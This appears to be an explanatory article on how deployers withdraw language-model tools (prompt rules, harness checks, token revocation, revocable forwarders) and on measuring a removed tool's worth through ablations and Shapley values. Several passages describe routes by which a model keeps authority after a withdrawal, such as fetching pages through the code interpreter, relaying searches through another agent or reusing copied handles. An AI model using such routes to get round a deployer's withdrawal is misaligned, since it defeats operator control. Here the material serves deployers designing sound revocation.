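# Withdrawing an AI model's tools, and what the model can still do without them

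## How a language model uses a tool

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues it. By itself a model can only write, so developers connect it to tools, which are outside functions such as a web search, a code interpreter or an airline's booking system. The model can request a tool in writing and then read the result. The deployer, who runs the model for users, decides which tools it has. Developers usually list the tools in each request they send to the model, as OpenAI's *Function calling* describes for the GPT models, so a deployer can remove a tool between requests without retraining the model.

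When a deployer withdraws a tool, the model loses access to it, but the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that determine what the model writes, do not change. The model may still be able to do some of what the tool did. How much it can do depends on what the tool supplied.

### One call, step by step

A bare model answers one input and stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop, and its tool requests have no effect without a harness, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Some developers use "harness" only for the loop that runs the calls, and call the prompts and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Others, including the makers of the coding product Claude Code, use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense suits questions about access better.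 In that sense, the harness is the software around a model that shows it the available tools, runs its calls and returns the results.

Most commercial services hide the text that passes between the two. OpenAI prints it in full in its guide to the format of the gpt-oss models, with a made-up weather function as the example. The call goes like this:

1. The harness puts a description of the tool into the model's input. It consists of a name, `get_current_weather`, a one-line account of what the function does, and the arguments it takes (a city and, optionally, a temperature unit). The user's question about the weather in San Francisco follows.
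2. The model writes a short note to the effect that it needs the function, then a request addressed to it: `{"location":"San Francisco"}`. A marker at the end of the request signals the harness to stop generating text.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the function. The model does nothing in the meantime.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text, `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}`, under the function's name, and starts the model again on everything so far: description, question, note, request and result.
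5. The model continues from there. It may write an answer for the user or another request, and in the second case the loop runs again.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the same loop and states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's program runs most tools. For a few, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and one request from the developer may trigger several searches before an answer comes back.

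The model receives a text description of the function before the call and a text result afterwards, but never the function's code. Nothing in that text distinguishes a live reading from a value the programmer typed in. In OpenAI's sample, a horoscope function returns the same prediction, about befriending a baby otter, for every sign of the zodiac. In a weather example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the programmer has typed "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy" where a real lookup would go, and the model reports it as the current weather in San Francisco.

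Something similar can happen with a tool's inputs. Anthropic warns that if a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a city, some models may guess one, such as New York, and send a well-formed request, so the call goes through.

Tool descriptions take up room in the input, and developers pay for them by the token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because accuracy is higher with a small set. Some models are also trained to use particular tools, and deleting a tool's description from the input does not undo that training. For common tools such as the command shell and the text editor, Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact tool definitions it publishes, and reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a browser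 and a Python interpreter.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how it gives developers one common interface instead of a custom connector for each source. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the AI application calls them as a client. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the project's main software kits.

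### One question, with search and without it

Suppose a user asks which version of the MCP specification is newest, and the model's training text ends in early 2026. The trace below is invented, but its dates are real. The project published a version on 28 July 2026 and the one before it in November 2025.

To let a model search, the harness tells it about a search tool that takes a query. The model writes a request with the query "latest MCP specification version". The request would look much like the sample call in the July announcement from Model Context Protocol (MCP). That call names a tool, `search`, and gives it one argument, "otters". The harness runs the search and pastes the opening lines of the announcement into the model's context. The model answers that the newest version dates from 28 July 2026, and it can cite the page.

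Now the deployer removes the search tool and the user asks again. The input contains the question but no tool description. The model answers that the newest version is the one from November 2025. This answer is as fluent as the first and was true when the training text ended. A better reply would add that the model's information stops in early 2026 and that a newer version may exist. A worse one would claim to have checked the project's website. The harness would deliver any of these three replies, because each is only text.

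The November answer comes from parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its weights (also called parameters) alone. During training, a developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting a large body of text, and many facts in that text become recoverable from the finished model. The text ends at some date, and answering questions after training does not change the weights. News from one conversation is therefore unavailable in the next unless software stores it and puts it back into the input. OpenAI's sample input for gpt-oss shows the resulting gap, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a current date of 28 June 2025.

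Training text lacks private information as well as recent information. A company's customer records, for example, would be missing however late the cutoff date. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "static parametric knowledge" among the constraints that tools relieve, along with the risk of hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements.

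Still, a model can do a lot with what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge). Anthropic advises developers that summarisation, translation and general-knowledge questions need no tool, and by default Claude answers directly when the knowledge is stable. If the advice is right, losing search should make little difference on questions of that kind.

### What the three families of tool supply

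Search gives a model information it lacks. The browser tool that OpenAI describes for gpt-oss has separate functions for searching, opening a page, and finding a phrase on it. Anthropic offers web search for information past the knowledge cutoff and returns the sources with the answer. Without search, a model may give the same correct answer from its weights, but the user has no page to check it against.

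Code execution lets a model compute exactly. A model can multiply two long numbers by writing out the working, but it could get any digit wrong along the way. An interpreter that runs a correct line of code gets the product right every time. The Python tool for gpt-oss keeps its variables from one call to the next, can save files, and stops any run after 120 seconds. Anthropic runs Python and shell commands in a sandboxed container, an isolated environment meant to keep the code away from other systems.

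The families of tools overlap, though, because an interpreter can do far more than arithmetic. If its environment has a network connection, a few lines of code can fetch a web page. OpenAI's standard description of the Python tool lists internet access as "UNKNOWN" and dependent on the machines in use. A deployer who removes search but keeps the interpreter would want to check whether it can reach the internet.

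A model can act on the world through external APIs. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other programs. A model can use one to send an email, update a record or issue a refund. Many APIs only look things up, and OpenAI's examples include both fetching a customer's account details and refunding a lost order. Anthropic says that the model can describe actions like the refund, which change something outside the model, "but only a tool can perform them".

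The notation that Xu and colleagues use makes the difference exact. They write a tool call as

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

where *d* is the tool, *u* the arguments that the model has written, and *s* the state of the environment before the call. Two things come out: *f*, the feedback that the model reads, and *s′*, the state of the environment afterwards. A weather lookup leaves the state as it was, for practical purposes, and its whole value lies in *f*. With a refund the value lies in *s′*, where money has moved, and *f* is a receipt.

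In this account, the model at each step either calls a tool from its inventory or finishes with an answer *y*. If the inventory is empty, the model can only finish. The answer *y* can still be any text, including the text a search would have returned or a perfect imitation of the receipt, but no answer can turn *s* into *s′*.

People who test agents (models that act in a loop using tools) regularly have to distinguish what an agent says it did from what it actually did. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. The same guide cites WebArena, a set of browser-based test tasks whose graders check that the agent placed an order, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

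A person can act for a model that has no tools. The model tends to list the steps, and the user carries them out one by one. Granados (2026) complains about this in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* and says Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to address it. The email still gets sent, but through the user's access. The model can't see the screen and has to infer what is happening there, which Granados says can lead the work in the wrong direction for hours.

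### Two meanings of "capability"

AI developers use "capability" to mean what a model can do, such as mathematics or writing software. "Ability" is the safer word for this, because in computer security a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it.

A file on a Unix computer shows the security sense. The path `/etc/passwd` names a file, but anyone can type a path, and typing it confers no right to read anything. When a program opens the file successfully, the operating system gives it a file descriptor, an entry in a table that the program cannot alter directly. Holding the descriptor is the permission. A tool's name in a model's input resembles the path more than the descriptor. A model can write a request for `get_current_weather` whether or not any software stands ready to run it, and the right to run it sits elsewhere, in the harness and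 in whatever passwords and keys the harness holds. (A deployer can therefore cut access at more than one layer.)

In the security sense, then, revoking a capability ends a right to use something. How much ability a model loses when a deployer withdraws its access to a tool is an empirical question. Because "capability" also means ability, it is easy to assume that the model loses the ability along with the right.

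What a model can still do after losing a tool depends on substitution, which means reaching a result without the tool normally used for it. The model may use another tool, as when one that has lost web search fetches a page with the code interpreter. A model that has lost the interpreter may instead reason in text, working through a calculation line by line. A model may also draw on parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights and was the source of the November answer about MCP. It can combine these routes, for example by recalling a formula from its weights and then working it through in text.

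Without a tool, a model may be able to use another tool, recall a fact, or reason in writing. These alternatives are not equally good, and some tasks rule some of them out. A recalled fact may be out of date and a written calculation may contain a mistake, but either can still give the right answer. Recall and reasoning produce only text, however, so they cannot add a reservation to an airline's database unless a person or a program acts on that text. Another tool may be able to reach the booking system.

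## How a deployer grants and withdraws a tool

A model needs four things to search the web. The harness must describe the search tool in the model's input and run the requests the model writes. The harness also needs a credential, usually a secret key or token, that the search company accepts, and a network connection to that company's servers. A deployer grants the tool by supplying all four and can withdraw it by removing any one. The deployer can also leave them all in place and just ask the model not to search.

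### Five ways to end access

The weakest way to withdraw a tool is to ask the model not to use it. The deployer adds a sentence such as "Do not search the web" to the model's instructions but leaves the tool's description in the input. The sentence takes effect the next time the harness calls the model, and deleting it reverses the change. If the model writes a search request anyway, the harness runs it. A later message from the user, or text on a page the model has read, may lead the model to disregard the instruction. This method is probably good enough for cutting the cost of needless searches, where a lapse does little harm.

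Deleting the tool's description goes further, because the instructions then no longer mention the tool. The change applies from the next request, and putting the description back restores the tool. OpenAI's API also lets a developer keep the tool list and set `tool_choice` to `none`, which makes the model answer in text for that request. A deleted tool can still run if the harness accepts any call whose name it recognises. The model may still call the tool because earlier calls remain in the conversation or because its developer trained it with that tool, as OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a browser.

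A harness can block a withdrawn tool by checking each request before running it. If it refuses a search, for example, the model receives an error message such as "permission denied" instead of results. The check can stop even a request that the model has already written, and the deployer can restore the tool by changing a rule.

The check covers a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so a deployer can also withdraw part of a tool. A developer can give Anthropic's web search either a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, and can cap the number of searches in a request. An administrator has to switch on web search for the organisation before its developers can use it. Claude Code has rules that allow or deny individual tools, and a deny rule overrides an allow rule for the same tool.

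However, the harness can block only what passes through it. A script elsewhere on the same computer can keep searching if it has a copy of the search key. The model can also keep searching through a command shell, if it still has one that can reach the internet.

Revoking the credential stops the script from searching, because the search company then refuses its requests. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without knowing the password. The application gets an access token, a string that it sends with each request, and often a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies how an application can have a token cancelled by the server that issued it. The server may cancel related tokens too, according to the IETF's announcement of the standard (2013).

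Cancellation is supposed to be immediate, but Lodderstedt acknowledges in the final draft of the standard that some servers may learn of it later than others. The delay can be longer for tokens that contain their own expiry date and proof of origin, because a service that checks only the token itself will accept it until it expires.

After a revocation, the harness determines how the company's refusal appears to the model, typically as an "unauthorised" error. Every program that used the token loses access, including any the deployer had forgotten about. Restoring access takes more work than editing a rule, since the application needs a new token and the user may have to log in again.

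In the 2013 standard, the application itself sends the cancellation request, which is awkward if the deployer no longer trusts the application. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes letting a security team's software, or the service that handles a company's logins, send a server a request to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. Parecki published the proposal as a draft in February.

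The deployer can also cut the network connection. A firewall rule stops new connections within seconds, and the model receives a timeout or a connection error. The rule applies to every program inside the network, whatever token it uses, but a program on another network can still search with a valid token. Cancelling a token stops its use on every network but doesn't affect programs with other tokens, so a deployer who has to be sure that searching has stopped would both cut the connection and cancel the token.

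The strongest form of this method is to close the service. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature on 3 July 2023, explaining that it sometimes reproduced a web page's full text when a user asked for it. The company restored browsing in late September. Until then, ChatGPT had to answer most questions from training text that ended in 2021, although paying subscribers could still install other companies' plugins to fetch web pages.

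Microsoft permanently closed its Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025. Deployers who had built search tools on them could not reverse the decision and had to find a replacement. Microsoft directed them to Grounding with Bing Search, a product within its Azure service for building agents. The Bing search engine itself kept running.

### When the tool list comes from someone else

With MCP, a deployer's tools may come from a server that another company runs, and that company can remove a tool at any time. The server should then notify the client that the tool list has changed. The notice does not contain the new list, so the client has to request it. A client that ignores the notice will keep giving the model the old tool descriptions.

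Some clients ignore a server's notice that its tools have changed. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users complain that the editor does not act on these notices during a session. They have to restart the session to get tools that appear late, such as those a server offers only after the user has logged in. If a server removed a tool, the same fault would leave an outdated description in the model's input. The model could then request a tool that no longer exists, and the server would return an error.

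The July 2026 version of MCP changed this arrangement. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions, and a server's tool list no longer varies between connections. An operator who used to hide a tool from a single connection now needs another method, such as refusing the call. Model Context Protocol's *Notifications* adds that, on the new version, a client receives notices only through a stream it has opened for them. Without such a stream, a client detects a withdrawal when it next requests the list or when a call fails.

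A deployer who uses these notices to end access therefore depends on other people's software to handle them. Refusing the call at the server works whether or not the client is up to date.

### Taking back a capability

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem long before language models. In 1966 Dennis and Van Horn, at MIT, proposed that each running computation should have a list of capabilities, in the security sense of unforgeable tokens, and be able to use only what was on the list. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Henry Levy's history of capability-based computers, describes the operations in their design. One, GRANT, copies a capability into the list of a subordinate computation, with whatever access rights the grantor chooses. Another, UNGRANT, deletes a capability from the subordinate's list.

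A harness has similar control over a model's tools, so a deployer who only wants to remove a tool from one model's list needs little more than UNGRANT. Withdrawal is harder when the holder of a capability can copy it and pass it on. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974) describes a case where program A gives program B a capability for some object X and later comes to trust B less. Giving B a weaker capability does not help, because B may keep the old one. A could search B's memory and remove every copy, but B would have to stop running during the search and may already have passed copies to other programs.

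Redell considers two blunter remedies. The system could forbid copying capabilities, but then B could not pass the capability even to a program it calls. Or X's owner could change X's identifier, which would make every existing capability for it useless. Companies do much the same when they replace a leaked API key, which locks out the thief but also means that every legitimate user needs the new key.

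Redell's solution is for A to give B access to an intermediary program, which he calls a caretaker, instead of the capability for X itself. A keeps the power to switch the caretaker off. Redell objects that calling an extra program at every access would be slow, so he designs a version that the operating system handles itself. The delay would hardly matter for a web search, which already involves a trip across the internet.

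Security researchers nevertheless went on writing that nobody could revoke a capability. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this the Irrevocability Myth and trace it to a true observation: once a program holds a capability, no other program can remove it. A grantor can still end the access that the capability leads to. Their version of Redell's method uses a pair of objects, a forwarder F and a revoker R. With a search tool it works like this:

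1. The deployer creates F and R. R holds the key to the search service, and F can only pass messages to R.
2. The deployer gives an agent access to F and keeps control of R.
3. The agent sends F the query "latest MCP specification version". F passes it to R, R sends it to the search service with the key, and the results come back by the same route.
4. The agent starts a second agent to help with the work and gives it access to F. It cannot give away the key, because it has never had it.
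5. The deployer tells R to stop, and R discards its connection to the search service.
6. Both agents can still send queries to F, but the queries go nowhere.

The deployer did not have to know that the second agent existed. One of Redell's goals for revocation was that a grantor should be able to end some people's access and leave other people's alone, without tracking where every copy has gone. A deployer who wants to cut off agents one at a time can give each its own forwarder.

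Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, write the method as a short program in E, a language built around capabilities. A version for the search tool in the more familiar language Python might be:

```python
def make_revocable(search):
    def forwarder(query):
        if search is None:
            raise PermissionError("Search withdrawn")
        return search(query)

    def revoke():
        nonlocal search
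        search = None

    return forwarder, revoke
```

The two inner functions share the variable `search`. The agent gets `forwarder` and the deployer keeps `revoke`. Once the deployer calls `revoke()`, the variable is empty and every later query produces an error.

In Python, hostile code in the same process could get around this arrangement by inspecting the variables inside a function and taking out the original `search`. E does not allow that. A deployer using Python would keep the forwarder in a separate process, out of reach of any code the model writes. An ordinary harness can already work this way. The model is given a tool's name, the harness holds the key, and the deployer controls the harness.

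Forwarders can also form a chain. Suppose a company gives a team access to search and the team gives it to an agent, each through its own forwarder. The team can cut off the agent, and the company can cut off both. In Redell's scheme, a user at the end of a chain has only the rights that every link allows. Anthropic's domain lists follow the same rule, so a developer's list for a single request can narrow the organisation's list but cannot add to it.

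The method works only if the resource does not give its users direct access to itself, a limitation Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote. If a search service returned a temporary login link along with its results, for example, the agent could use the link to bypass the forwarder.

Others have doubted the larger argument of *Capability Myths Demolished*. In a mailing-list thread named after the paper, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter, who liked it but thought it was cheating a little to answer objections with extensions to the capability model. That complaint seems weak for revocation, because Miller and Shapiro build the forwarder from functions already in the 1966 design. Gutmann (2015) objected in the same thread that a carefully chosen theoretical solution may not work in practice.

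Gutmann's objection is stronger here. Researchers used a verification tool to examine several capability patterns and found that some were secure within one programming language but vulnerable in a distributed system. They built working attacks on the revocable forwarder in a distributed version of E and also wrote fixes. Harnesses, tool servers and search companies usually run on different machines, so a deployer would want to test a forwarder across machines before relying on it.

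### Permission and authority

After step 6 above, the agents can still call F, but they can no longer search. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which determine what it can do to the things it can access directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs it is allowed to interact with. Revoking the forwarder ended the agents' authority to search but not their permission to call F.

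Someone can also have authority to read a file without having permission to read it. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice has permission to read the file `/etc/passwd`, but Bob doesn't. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it. His authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and talk to him, and on her willingness to pass the text on.

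Suppose a deployer removes web search from one agent but leaves it with another, and the two can exchange messages. The first agent has lost its permission to search, but if the second will run searches on request, the first keeps its authority because it can still get the results. Similarly, in the summer of 2023, when OpenAI had switched off browsing in ChatGPT, subscribers could still fetch a page through a plugin.

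A record of permissions may not show this kind of indirect access. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. The list would include Alice but not Bob. Likewise, an administrator's page that lists the agents with web search switched on would omit an agent that gets search results from another agent.

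To find out what a withdrawal has achieved, a deployer could draw the remaining permissions as arrows from the agent to each of its tools and from each tool to whatever it can reach. If no path leads to the search service, the agent has no authority to search by any route in the drawing. If there is a path, the answer is only "maybe", as Miller and Shapiro put it, because it depends on how the programs along the path behave. The second agent might refuse to relay searches, or a code interpreter might have no network connection. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and such limits, including limits on what a program can do now and on what it could eventually do.

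A drawing of this kind leaves out what a model already knows. Miller and Shapiro treat plain data differently from files and devices, because access to data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". Alice can have any number she can work out, even someone's private key. Similarly, a deployer can take away the search tool that would have returned a fact, but a model with that fact in its weights needs no permission to write it down.

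The distinction between permission and authority also affects how much access to grant. Under the principle of least privilege, as Miller, Yee and Shapiro state it, every part of a system should operate with the minimum privileges it needs for its task. Miller and Shapiro point out that this could mean the fewest permissions or the least authority, and that there is an "enormous difference" between the two.

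They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's shell gives the copying program two names. The program has to look the names up and open the files itself, so it needs access to any file that the user might have named. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes them to the program already open. The result is the same, but the second program could do its job with access to those two files and nothing else. (On an ordinary Unix system it runs with all the user's authority anyway.)

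A deployer has a similar choice when an agent needs to look things up in a company's manuals. The deployer could grant either a command shell or a tool that searches only the manuals. Each is one entry in the tool list, so the number of permissions looks the same, but the shell gives the agent far more authority. A deployer who grants the shell will also have more to track down when withdrawing it.

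### What withdrawal cannot reach

Redell notes that revocation cannot undo what a program did with a capability while it still had it. Results from earlier searches, for example, stay in the conversation after the deployer removes the search tool. If the model found the July 2026 version of MCP before then, it can keep citing that version for the rest of the conversation, and in later conversations if the harness saves notes between them. To remove the information, the deployer has to start a new conversation and delete the notes. Files that the agent saved elsewhere and emails that it sent are harder to recover.

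Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server that needs to keep track of something between calls gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The model normally writes those arguments, so the handle is likely to be in its input as text. Miller, Yee and Shapiro observe that a capability that is a plain string can be sent anywhere that data can. If a server accepted a handle from anyone who had it, removing the tool from one agent would not stop a second agent from using a copy of the handle. The server can prevent this by also checking the caller's credential.

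A model's developer has less control over the model's tools than a deployer does. When Anthropic or OpenAI sells access to a model through an API, the customer can attach its own tools. If the company stopped offering web search, a customer could write a function called `search`, describe it in each request and run it on its own computer with an API key from another search provider. The company would receive the description and the results as text. It could forbid such tools in its terms, or look for them in customers' requests and refuse to answer, but it could not cancel the key or disconnect the computer.

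Miller and Shapiro describe a similar limit. Alice can give Bob access to something and later revoke it, but she cannot remove rights that Bob had before they met. She can only require him to give them up as a condition of entry, like a host who asks guests to leave their phones at the door. A model company can set such conditions because its customers must keep returning to its servers.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over which tools the model can use. Anyone with suitable hardware can download gpt-oss, run it in a harness that follows OpenAI's published format, and connect it to whatever search service or interpreter they like. The person running the model writes the instructions and the tool list, controls the harness and the network, and holds the credentials. OpenAI could close a search service of its own, but the user could connect another.

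## How to measure what a removed tool was worth

To measure how much ability a model loses without a tool, a researcher can give it the same tasks with and without the tool. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component, holds the rest fixed and compares the results. Two ablations of the same tool can give very different results, because the loss depends on which other tools the model keeps and on how the researcher removes the tool.

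### Points, shares and solved sets

In an invented example, a model has two tools, web search and a command shell with an internet connection, and a researcher tests it on 100 tasks. It solves 20 tasks with no tools, 60 with only search, 58 with only the shell, and 62 with both.

If the researcher removes search and leaves the shell, the score falls from 62 to 58. The simplest measure of the loss is the drop of 4 points. Another is the share of the score that the model keeps, 58/62 or about 94%. Shares make it easier to compare an easy test with a hard one, where 4 points might be half the total. But the share is inflated when the model could do many of the tasks without tools. This model solves 20 tasks without any tool, so the two tools together add 42, and the shell alone adds 38 of those, or 90%.

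Neither measure shows which tasks the model solves. The 58 it solves without search might all be among the original 62. Or it might lose 24 of the original tasks and gain 20 others, which would matter to a user who relied on one of the 24. So it helps to compare the solved sets, the particular tasks the model gets right with and without search. The sets share 58 tasks in the first case and 38 in the second.

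Solved sets also help show whether a difference is due to chance. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compares GPT-5.4-mini with and without its best harness on 3,900 items, using McNemar's test, which counts only the items whose result changed. If *b* tasks went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is conventionally significant. With 24 tasks lost and 20 gained, it is 16/44, or 0.36. With 4 lost and none gained, the counts are too small for the formula, but four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. In both cases, 100 tasks are too few to establish a loss of 4 points.

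The same model can also score differently on the same test from one run to the next. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests models on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. With all their tools, one model scored 38, 36 and 38 in three runs, and another scored 43, 44 and 43. Removing only the interactive Lean session, or only Loogle, a search engine for Lean's library, changed the scores little. Removing the build tool, which compiles the model's code, had a larger effect. *AutoformBench* tested each removal only once, so a real loss of a point or two would have been hard to distinguish from the variation between runs.

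### When another tool can do the job

In the invented example, search seems to be worth only 4 points, although it raises the score from 20 to 60 when the model has no other tools. We can treat performance as a function *v*(*S*), the score the model gets with the set of tools *S*. A tool's marginal contribution to a set is *v*(*S*) minus *v*(*S* without the tool). This depends on both the tool and the set, so the same tool's marginal contribution can differ from one set to another.

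The model scores 62 with both tools. Removing only search lowers the score to 58, a loss of 4 points, and removing only the shell lowers it to 60, a loss of 2. Removing both lowers it to 20, a loss of 42. Adding the two separate losses would predict a loss of only 6. The other 36 points come from work that either tool can do, so the model loses them only when both tools are gone.

The questions in *AgentHop* (2026) require a model to follow citations from one scientific paper to another. The model has seven tools for searching, following references and reading. The experiment compared the full set of tools with the set without keyword search, and with no tools.

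| Model | No tools | All but keyword search | All seven tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.7% | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 48.6% | 79.3% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.3 codex lost 3.2 points without keyword search and 33.9 without any tools. *AgentHop* concludes that keyword search is dispensable, which is right as long as the model can follow references. But the experiment didn't include a test of keyword search without reference-following. Keyword search alone might have recovered much of the 33.9 points, in which case reference-following would have looked dispensable too.

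Some tools depend on others. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) studies agents that fix software faults. It removes services that supply logs, developers' chat messages and work tickets. The agent reaches all three through its command shell, so the experiment leaves the shell in place. Removing the shell would also have cut off the services, and the resulting loss in performance would have overstated the shell's own value.

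A tool's marginal contribution can also be negative. *Zephyrus* (2025) removed a weather-science agent's tools one at a time on half of the test questions. Most removals lowered the score, but the agent did very slightly better on easy and medium questions without its climate simulator. It had sometimes used the simulator for short-term forecasts, although its instructions recommended a separate forecasting tool. Without the simulator, it was more likely to pick the right tool.

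The measured worth of a tool depends on the tasks in the test. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) tested versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that lacked either search or a code interpreter. Without search, accuracy on factual questions fell by 32.5 points to 14.4%, while accuracy on mathematics rose by about 2 points to 62.7%. Without the interpreter, accuracy on mathematics fell by 17.7 points and accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. An average over both kinds of question would mostly reflect the proportion of each in the test. To find out what search is worth to its users, a deployer needs a test with questions like theirs.

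### Shapley values

Because a tool's marginal contribution depends on what else is there, people have looked for a single figure that takes every combination into account. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. For tools, one imagines adding them one by one in every possible order, notes how much each adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. With *n* tools, the formula for tool *i* is

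φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of tools in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tools in *S* come before *i*.

Two tools have only two orders, so the invented example is quick to work out.

| Tool | Points added when it comes first | Points added when it comes second | Shapley value |
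|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 40 | 4 | 22 |
| Shell | 38 | 2 | 20 |

The values add up to 42 points, the whole gain from having tools. They are a reasonable way to split the credit, or a bill between two departments that each supply a tool. They are a poor guide to withdrawal, because a deployer who removes only search loses 4 points, not 22. Removing both tools loses 42.

Very different pairs of tools can have the same Shapley values. Suppose instead that the model scored 20 with no tools, 42 with search only, 40 with the shell only and 62 with both. Search would add 22 points and the shell 20, whichever was added first, so the Shapley values would be the same as before. But here neither tool can substitute for the other, so removing search would lower the score by the full 22 points. Shapley values average over these scores, so the deployer has to look at the score for each set of tools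 to tell the two cases apart.

Collecting those scores takes many runs, because *n* tools form 2ⁿ possible sets, which is 256 for eight tools and more than a million for twenty. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) reduces this to about 130 runs for eight tools by removing each tool once and then sampling some of the larger combinations at random. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, removing the tool with the highest value changed the answers by 0.67 on a scale of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.05 for the tool with the lowest value.

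That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the method behind it does not measure correctness. Horovicz defines *v*(*S*) as the similarity between the model's answer with the tools in *S* and its answer with all of them, and measures the damage from a removal in the same way. If the model gets a question wrong with all its tools and right without one of them, the method counts the improvement as a loss. This matters in practice because some models do get more answers right when a tool is removed. *Eta Given Delta* avoids the problem by defining a tool's usefulness as its effect on the expected correctness of the final answer.

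### The tool-use tax

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model might do worse with a tool than without it. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on two sets of questions. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems, for which the models had a calculator. HotPotQA questions require combining facts from several passages, and for these the models could also search and read sentences and compare values.

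The researchers had another model add distracting text to the questions. Some of it was background on the same theme, and some described people or things that a reader might confuse with the ones in the question. The researchers also paraphrased the evidence or hedged it with words such as "reportedly".

To separate the effects of a tool, they built a chain of four conditions, each of which adds one thing to the one before:

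1. The model reasons step by step in ordinary text.
2. The model gets a prompt in the format for tool calls, but has no tool.
3. The model makes tool calls and receives replies, but the replies are stubs with nothing useful in them.
4. The tools work.

The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.44 | 91.40 | 90.72 |
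| Tool-call formatting only | 84.84 | 78.56 | 86.76 |
| Tools that return nothing useful | 30.64 | 50.92 | 48.84 |
| Working tools | 52.08 | 75.76 | 76.60 |

All three models did best with no tool at all. Zhang and colleagues split the difference between the top and bottom rows into three parts:

Acc(working tools) − Acc(plain reasoning) = Δ_sty + Δ_frc + Δ_cmp

Δ_sty is the effect of the formatting, Δ_frc the effect of going through the calling procedure, and Δ_cmp the effect of real results from the tool. For GPT-4.1-mini, the formatting lowered the score by 90.72 − 86.76 = 3.96 points. The calling procedure lowered it by another 86.76 − 48.84 = 37.92 points, a loss called the tool-use tax. Real results then raised it by 76.60 − 48.84 = 27.76 points. The net effect is −3.96 − 37.92 + 27.76 = −14.12 points.

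The parts always add up to the total because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. They still depend on each other, since each is a marginal contribution to whatever the chain has already added. A chain in another order might divide the 14.12 points differently.

Two ways of ablating the calculator give opposite estimates of its worth to GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions. If a researcher leaves the tool in place but blanks its output, accuracy falls from 76.60 to 48.84, which suggests that the calculator adds almost 28 points. If the researcher removes the tool and all mention of it, accuracy rises from 76.60 to 90.72, which suggests that the model does 14 points better without it. Only the full removal shows how the model does without a calculator, because blanking the output shows how badly it copes with a broken one.

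A deployer faces much the same choice. Deleting a tool's description brings the model close to plain reasoning, while leaving a stub that accepts calls but returns nothing useful puts it in the third row's condition. An error message saying the tool is gone may work better than a stub, since the model can then change its approach, but the experiment did not test this.

We can work out from the published figures how removing the tools changed which questions GPT-4.1-mini solved. With working tools, it got 585 of 2,500 questions wrong, counting each version of a question separately. By plain reasoning without tools, it solved 408 of those 585 and got the other 177 wrong. It also solved 1,860 (97%) of the 1,915 questions it had solved with tools, and failed the other 55.

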